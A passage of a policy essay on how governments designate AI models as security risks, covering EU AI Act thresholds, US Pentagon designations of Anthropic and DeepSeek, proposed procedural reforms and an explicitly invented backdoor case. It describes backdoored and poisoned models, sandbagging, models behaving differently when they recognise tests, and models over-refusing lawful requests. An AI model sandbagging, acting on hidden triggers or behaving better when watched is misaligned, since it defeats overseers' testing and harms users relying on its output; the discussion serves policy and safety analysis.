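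1. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.
2. Under Article 52, the developer can argue in its notification that the model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument inadequate, the classification stands.
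3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Article 90 requires the panel to give the facts and reasons for its alert.
4. For such a designation, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII. They include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. The law presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.
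5. Six months after such a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed reasons. The Commission need not agree to one. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

Anyone with the basic facts about a model can estimate whether it crosses the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter (the weights the model uses at any one time) and each token, or piece of text, that it learns from. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1:

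6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold, so the EU would not presume that V3 poses systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it under Annex XIII. A model can therefore fall below the EU's threshold while the US government removes it from every civilian agency as a security threat. The two decisions are consistent because officials can infer something about a model's capability from the amount of computing, but not who receives its users' data.

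Security lists could still borrow from the procedure. A developer knows in advance what will trigger the presumption, can answer it with evidence about its own model, and knows when it can request a reassessment. The Commission must publish a list of the models concerned, so hosts and users can check whether a model is on it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as a rough rule, someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A security list would need a boundary that is just as clear but drawn differently, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a political bias or plant a backdoor.

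Other parts would transfer badly. Hostility has no numerical threshold as neat as the 10^25 threshold for computing. A presumption that the developer must rebut is tolerable when the result is more testing, but much harsher when the result is exclusion. Six months is also a long wait for a developer that releases a new model every three months.

### What tests can and cannot prove

If a model does something in a test, such as stealing passwords in a simulation, that is good evidence that it can do it. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A test can therefore support officials' claim that a model has a dangerous ability or weakness better than it can support a developer's claim that it doesn't.

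Even a long run of clean results leaves some doubt. If a model passes all of *n* randomly chosen tests, and the tests resemble real use, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000, so an agency that sends the model a million requests might see almost 1,000 failures.

The calculation does not work if a model has a hidden trigger. In an experiment published in January 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who left the year at 2023 would have found nothing wrong, however many tests they ran. Planting a trigger may also be fairly easy. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute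 and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase.

Testers sometimes guess a trigger correctly. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions, but 27 per cent when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the open weights, so the result applies to copies on American servers too. The company thought the pattern was more likely an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than sabotage. A test can show that a behaviour exists without showing that anyone intended it. Whether it was intended could decide a case under Section 3252, which requires an adversary, but might make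 no difference under Section 4713.

The evidence is weaker still when models can recognise tests. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript of a test and one of real use, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Anthropic reported that September that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was probably being tested, and that it behaved somewhat worse in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

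Suppose a model identifies 80 per cent of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it treats as real. Testers will record misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of tests, a fifth of the rate in actual use. Finding misbehaviour is stronger evidence than finding none, though a model may also misbehave because a scenario seems fictional. Testers can reduce the problem by using records of real work, but they can't be sure they have removed it.

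### Can opacity justify listing one model?

The Department of Homeland Security wrote that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". No developer could disprove that claim, because engineers can check a model's files for ordinary malicious software but cannot yet rule out a hidden trigger by examining its billions of weights. This limit applies to every large model, including those that agencies would buy instead.

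In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit's judges pressed both sides on whether a model's opacity could justify a designation, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. In California, the Pentagon conceded that other models were just as opaque.

If every model is equally opaque, opacity is a reason to take precautions with all of them, such as limiting their network access and checking their work, but not a reason to exclude a particular one.

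A model's opacity does make other reasons for distrust more serious. If a supplier of steel bolts has ties to a hostile state, the buyer can test the bolts, but testing a model cannot fully reassure the buyer, so its developer's ties have to matter more. This is the best argument for keeping even American-hosted copies of R1 out of sensitive systems. Chinese law can compel DeepSeek to cooperate with the state, and nobody can verify that it never did so while training the model. But the argument depends on evidence about DeepSeek, which the company can answer better than a claim about what its weights might contain. The argument also weakens as a copy moves further from DeepSeek's control, though fine-tuning does not reliably remove a hidden trigger.

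For a developer without such ties, officials need a measured difference between its model and the alternatives. Suppose an agency runs the same 1,000 lawful requests on five models, and four refuse between 10 and 20 of them while the fifth refuses 150. The agency then has a reason to exclude the fifth, even though all five are black boxes. If the fifth instead refuses 15, its developer's openness about its restrictions is not evidence that the model is less reliable than the others.

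Treating that openness as a danger would also make models harder to assess. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Developers might become equally careful about publishing the principles they train into their models, and officials would then have to test each model to find its limits.

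## What would a fair designation procedure for AI look like?

Under a fair procedure, officials would publish their criteria, have someone outside the department buying the AI check the technical claims, hear from the company before deciding, and let the designation expire unless they renewed it. Most of these steps appear in some law or bill, but no single law contains them all.

Scholars have made the general case for more procedure. Elena Chachko argues in *Administrative National Security* (2020) that sanctions, watchlists and similar measures against individual targets have become routine administrative decisions. That makes each one hard to defend as an exceptional act of foreign policy. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (2023), a study of security reviews of business deals by Kristen Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang, suggests that courts may have reason to defer less to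 officials as they apply the idea of national security to more of the economy. Legislators and the briefs in Anthropic's case offer more detailed proposals.

### The proposed changes to Section 3252

In June 2026 Representative George Whitesides of California proposed an amendment to Section 3252, which the House Armed Services Committee (2026) published among the amendments to the annual defence bill. Before excluding an American supplier, the Pentagon would have to:

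- send it an unclassified summary detailed enough to answer, and give it 30 days to reply;
- record the evidence, the alternatives that officials considered, and why those alternatives would not work;
- tell Congress that it is not excluding the supplier for refusing contract terms, which the amendment would forbid.

These rules would have prevented most of the faults that Judge Lin found in the Section 3252 designation of Anthropic. But the amendment would not change Section 4713, under which the Pentagon won, so officials could use that law against the next developer. The amendment would also keep the secretary's power to restrict court review, and would extend Section 3252 to the termination of existing contracts. It includes no outside technical assessment or expiry date.

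The amendment is also unclear about which companies it protects. The committee's summary refers to suppliers with facility security clearances, but the text does not require a clearance and covers any company that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency has not identified as being under foreign ownership, control or influence. A foreign AI laboratory that the agency has never reviewed could argue that it is protected.

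The committee approved the defence bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the full House passed it in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The committee probably adopted Whitesides' amendment, since a cybersecurity measure from the same package appears in the House bill (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In October the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions, and the amendment may not survive.

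Other proposals would make designations more powerful. An amendment by Representative Elise Stefanik in the same package would send companies on the Section 1260H list to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the interagency body that recommends government-wide exclusions. A company could then lose all its federal business over a mistake like the one about WuXi's shareholder. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Seeks to Bolster Supply Chain Security for Federal Agencies* (2024) describes a 2024 Senate bill that would have let Congress itself identify companies for exclusion. That approach is dangerous because a company may be unable to overturn its exclusion in court, as Kaspersky's failed lawsuits show.

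### Britain's vendor notices and the EU's proposal

Britain separates deciding whether a vendor is a risk from deciding what to do about it. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, a minister can designate a vendor by notice and then direct telecoms companies to limit their use of its equipment. The minister must normally consult the vendor and give reasons, unless doing so would harm national security. The restrictions must be proportionate to their purpose.

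The government used these powers against Huawei in October 2022, after consulting the company and the telecoms operators. It told 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The consultation led to a more workable timetable, with 11 more months than the government had first proposed for removing the equipment from the core of the networks, but it did not change the government's view of Huawei.

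In January 2026, the European Commission proposed rules on high-risk technology suppliers as part of a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The Commission would identify countries that pose a cybersecurity concern, then list suppliers based in or controlled from those countries. It could restrict the use of their products in important systems across 18 critical sectors, such as energy and transport. Mobile operators would have three years to remove listed suppliers' components. A supplier could apply for an exemption by showing that it had dealt with the risk.

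The exemption improves on the No Adversarial AI Act, which offers no such way off its list. But the Commission would still start from the supplier's nationality, and the supplier would have to prove it deserved different treatment.

### Criteria and a technical finding

The main dispute about criteria is whether a supplier must have a bad motive to be designated. The D.C. Circuit majority did not require one. Judge Henderson's dissent, as quoted by CCIA, would have limited Section 4713 to "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google and Amazon, had objected in March to designating a company over a procurement dispute, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect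 the AI Industry*.

Congress could create separate findings for hostile suppliers and unreliable products. Officials who believed that a developer had planted a backdoor would need evidence of hostile conduct. If they only feared that a model would refuse lawful requests, they could measure how often it did so and exclude it from the relevant tasks. The Pentagon could still reject Claude for weapons work, but it could not call Anthropic a potential saboteur to do so.

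A department that wants to exclude a supplier can currently assess the technical risk itself. According to a brief by TechNet and other trade associations, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit after designating Anthropic that it was still investigating whether the company's models "may contain technical exploits". Except in an emergency, officials should finish this kind of investigation before they designate a supplier.

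Under the broader exclusion orders that the 2018 act allows, officials must consult the Federal Acquisition Security Council and consider listed factors about the product's safety and reliability. The council brings in other agencies, but it is not a testing laboratory. Britain relied on its National Cyber Security Centre for technical advice about Huawei. The closest American equivalent for AI is CAISI, but it would need the right to publish its own summary of its findings, because the commerce secretary presented its DeepSeek results as a victory for American AI.

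If the evidence is about ownership, a financial analyst outside the buying department should check it instead. In WuXi's case, officials had misread a table of fund holdings, and testing the company's laboratory equipment would not have revealed the mistake.

### Notice, reply and secret evidence

Thirty days is the standard time to reply under Section 4713 and Whitesides' amendment. The Entity List committee gives no time to reply, and British ministers can set the length of a consultation. Thirty days seems reasonable for a technical accusation, because the developer may need to repeat a test, but two weeks could be enough for a dispute about one shareholder.

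Time to respond is useful only if the notice contains specific allegations to answer. The formal letter to Anthropic contained "two paragraphs of boilerplate", according to JD Supra's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation*. The company received the written determination 15 days later. A proper notice would identify the model version, the alleged conduct, the evidence for each criterion, and the proposed restriction.

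For an open-weight model, officials should also notify the main companies that host or modify it. Officials cannot find everyone who has downloaded the model, so they could publish a short request for information when secrecy is unnecessary, or wait until the final decision and let affected suppliers ask for a correction.

Whitesides would let officials withhold secret facts from the company and send them to Congress. This protects sources, but members of Congress are unlikely to know whether an accusation about a company's training data is true. It would be better to give the company an unclassified summary and let a lawyer and a technical expert with security clearances examine the full evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology also supported Anthropic in court, but their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) concerns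 AI surveillance and offers no alternative procedure for secret evidence.

### A narrow decision, prompt review and expiry

In its final decision, the agency should answer the company's main points and explain why each milder restriction would fail. It could, for instance, keep a model off the internet or exclude one version from sensitive systems instead of banning everything the developer makes. The Pentagon favours a ban throughout its supply chain, to keep Claude from coming back in through contractors' products.

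That concern is legitimate, but a broad ban can be very hard to follow. TechNet points out that contractors often cannot tell which lines of code Claude helped to write or cleanly remove them. The 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment at least gave contractors clear wording and deadlines. An order about an AI model should state whether it covers the model's output, fine-tuned copies of the model, and programs the model helped to write.

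A company should be able to go to court immediately, and Congress should tell the court to give the case priority. The D.C. Circuit decided Anthropic's petition 200 days after the company filed it, which is quick for such a case, but the Section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. A target of 90 days for cases without complicated secret evidence would be ambitious but possible. This target would work with either the close review the former judges want or the deference the government asks for.

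If the judges find a serious error but leave the designation in place, they should set a date on which the designation lapses unless the agency has made a new decision. The D.C. Circuit used a similar deadline in 2012 to make the State Department decide whether to keep the People's Mojahedin on its list of foreign terrorist organizations.

Designations should also expire after a year unless officials renew them on current evidence. The EU reviews its terrorist list every six months, while British ministers must review vendor notices only "from time to time". A company on the yearly Section 1260H list must apply if it wants officials to reconsider its listing. JD Supra's *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE* describes the application process, which the department announced in January 2025. An amendment in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CHM EN BLOC 1* would extend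 the list's reporting requirement from 2030 to 2035.

If designations expired every year, officials would have to check whether a company had changed owners or replaced a faulty model. They might let a dangerous supplier's designation lapse by accident, but a reminder three months before the deadline would make this unlikely. At renewal, the company should get a new chance to reply only if the grounds or the relevant facts have changed.

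### A fast track for emergencies

Whitesides' amendment would require notice within three days of an emergency exclusion, while Section 4713 requires it only "as soon as practicable." Neither text sets a date for a hearing or cancels the order if officials miss a deadline.

American law has models for stricter time limits. A temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without notice to the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the immediate suspension of an indicted bank official under a law that entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing.

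An emergency procedure for AI could work as follows:

1. **Day 0:** A senior official signs a temporary order and explains in writing why warning this particular target would be dangerous, or why the government cannot wait for its reply.
2. **By day 3:** The company receives the reasons and an unclassified summary of any secret evidence.
3. **By day 14:** An official who took no part in the investigation or any contract negotiations holds a hearing.
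4. **By day 30:** The agency makes a final decision.

The order would lapse automatically if the agency missed any of these deadlines. A judge could extend the order once, by up to 14 days, if the company had caused the delay or a test needed more time. The agency could not issue the same order again without new evidence.

Under this timetable, Anthropic, which was designated on 3 March 2026, would have had a hearing by 17 March and a final decision by 2 April. The Pentagon did not reaffirm its decision until June. The government would probably call fixed deadlines dangerous in wartime, but after an order lapsed, officials would lose only the power to make others stop using the product and could still stop using it themselves.

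### An invented case: the backdoor in Heron

Suppose a Norwegian developer with no American office published an open-weight model called Heron in June 2026, and thousands of companies now use it. On 1 March 2027, engineers at the US Department of Energy, who use a copy of Heron to check their software, notice that it approves a login program with an obvious flaw whenever a comment in the code contains a certain phrase.

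The engineers disconnect Heron the same day, which they can do without a designation. On 3 March the department issues a temporary order that bars its contractors from connecting any copy of Heron to sensitive systems but still lets them use it on isolated computers.

| Date | Stage | What it reveals | Government staff-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2027 | Notice to the developer, the main hosts and the contractor that supplied the copy | The developer has not changed its published file since June 2026 | 10 |
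| 12 March | Technical finding by an outside testing centre | The phrase works on the department's copy but not on the published file | 60 |
| 15 March | A cleared expert reads an intercepted message | A foreign intelligence service described planting the flaw in October 2026, four months after Heron's release | 15 |
| 16 March | Hearing | The contractor fine-tuned its copy in November, using data from an outside broker | 15 |
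| 31 March | Final decision | There is no evidence against the developer; the ban now covers only the contractor's copy and products built on it | 10 |
| 25 June | Court ruling | Nobody tested one of the products that the ban covers; the department has 30 days to test it or release it | 60 |
| 31 March 2028 | Expiry | The contractor has replaced the data and retrained its model, so the department does not renew the ban | 15 |

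The testing centre first compares digital fingerprints, short codes computed from each file. The codes differ, so the department's copy is not identical to the published one. The difference alone proves little, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the code. The centre therefore runs the same programs through both copies, with and without the phrase.

Without these steps, the department might have designated the Norwegian developer and considered the problem solved. The broker would have kept selling the poisoned data to people who train other models. The hearing leads investigators to the broker, so it improves security as well as protecting the developer.

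The government spends 185 staff-days on the whole case, which costs about $280,000 at an assumed $1,500 a day. Honest hosts also lose some business for four weeks, and the contractor has to retrain its model. All these figures are invented, and a real investigation could cost several times more.

The conclusion would be different if the phrase also worked on the published file. The department could then reasonably ban each copy from sensitive systems until someone showed that copy was safe. It would still need more evidence to call the developer hostile, since someone else might have poisoned the original training data. Even a clean test would not rule out another backdoor, so agencies should still limit what Heron can do on their networks.

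### Objections

**Notice could tip off the target.** In Heron's case, the foreign intelligence service might also learn which phrase the engineers had found. The department could withhold the phrase from the public summary and show it to the developer's cleared expert. The temporary order would already protect sensitive systems by the time anyone received notice. These safeguards work less well against a developer that could destroy the only evidence, so investigators should secure copies before giving notice.

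**Companies could game published criteria.** If a rule covers firms that are at least 50 per cent owned by a designated company, the owner can cut its stake to 49 per cent and keep control through a contract. Officials should therefore publish the factors that matter, including informal control, but not every threshold or test question. Some apparent gaming is harmless, because a developer that really removes a hostile investor to meet the criteria has done what the government wanted.

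**A serious objection is that agencies could have too many cases.** An American panel had approved more than 100 Chinese firms for the Entity List by June 2026. If each case took 185 staff-days, those firms alone would take more than 18,500 staff-days, or about 80 people working for a year. But most of those cases probably do not need a laboratory test, and many companies will not reply or sue. Agencies could use a paper procedure for simple ownership questions and hold technical hearings only for disputed claims about a model. They could also group companies whose cases depend on the same evidence.

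An American agency cannot easily punish a foreign company for lying if the company has no American staff or property. But it can ask for original documents, give little weight to claims that nobody can verify, and draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company refuses a reasonable request. Some of the most useful replies require no trust, because they show that officials misread their own sources. Congress would have to extend the procedure to foreign firms by statute, since many have no constitutional right to a hearing.

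**A designation goes further than a buying decision.** In Anthropic's case, the government argued that a hearing after the designation was clearly enough for a procurement decision, because the government had not shut the company out of its trade. TechNet replied that the designation closed the Pentagon's supply chain to Anthropic and so required the same safeguards as a debarment. The government is right about ordinary purchases, since no agency could hold a hearing for every losing bidder. But a designation also shuts the supplier out of future competitions and binds contractors.

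A demanding procedure might tempt officials to avoid formal designations and quietly tell contractors which models to drop. The developer then could not respond to a notice or appeal a decision. Congress could reduce this risk by defining "designation" to include any instruction, written or spoken, that officials give contractors to avoid a named supplier on security grounds.
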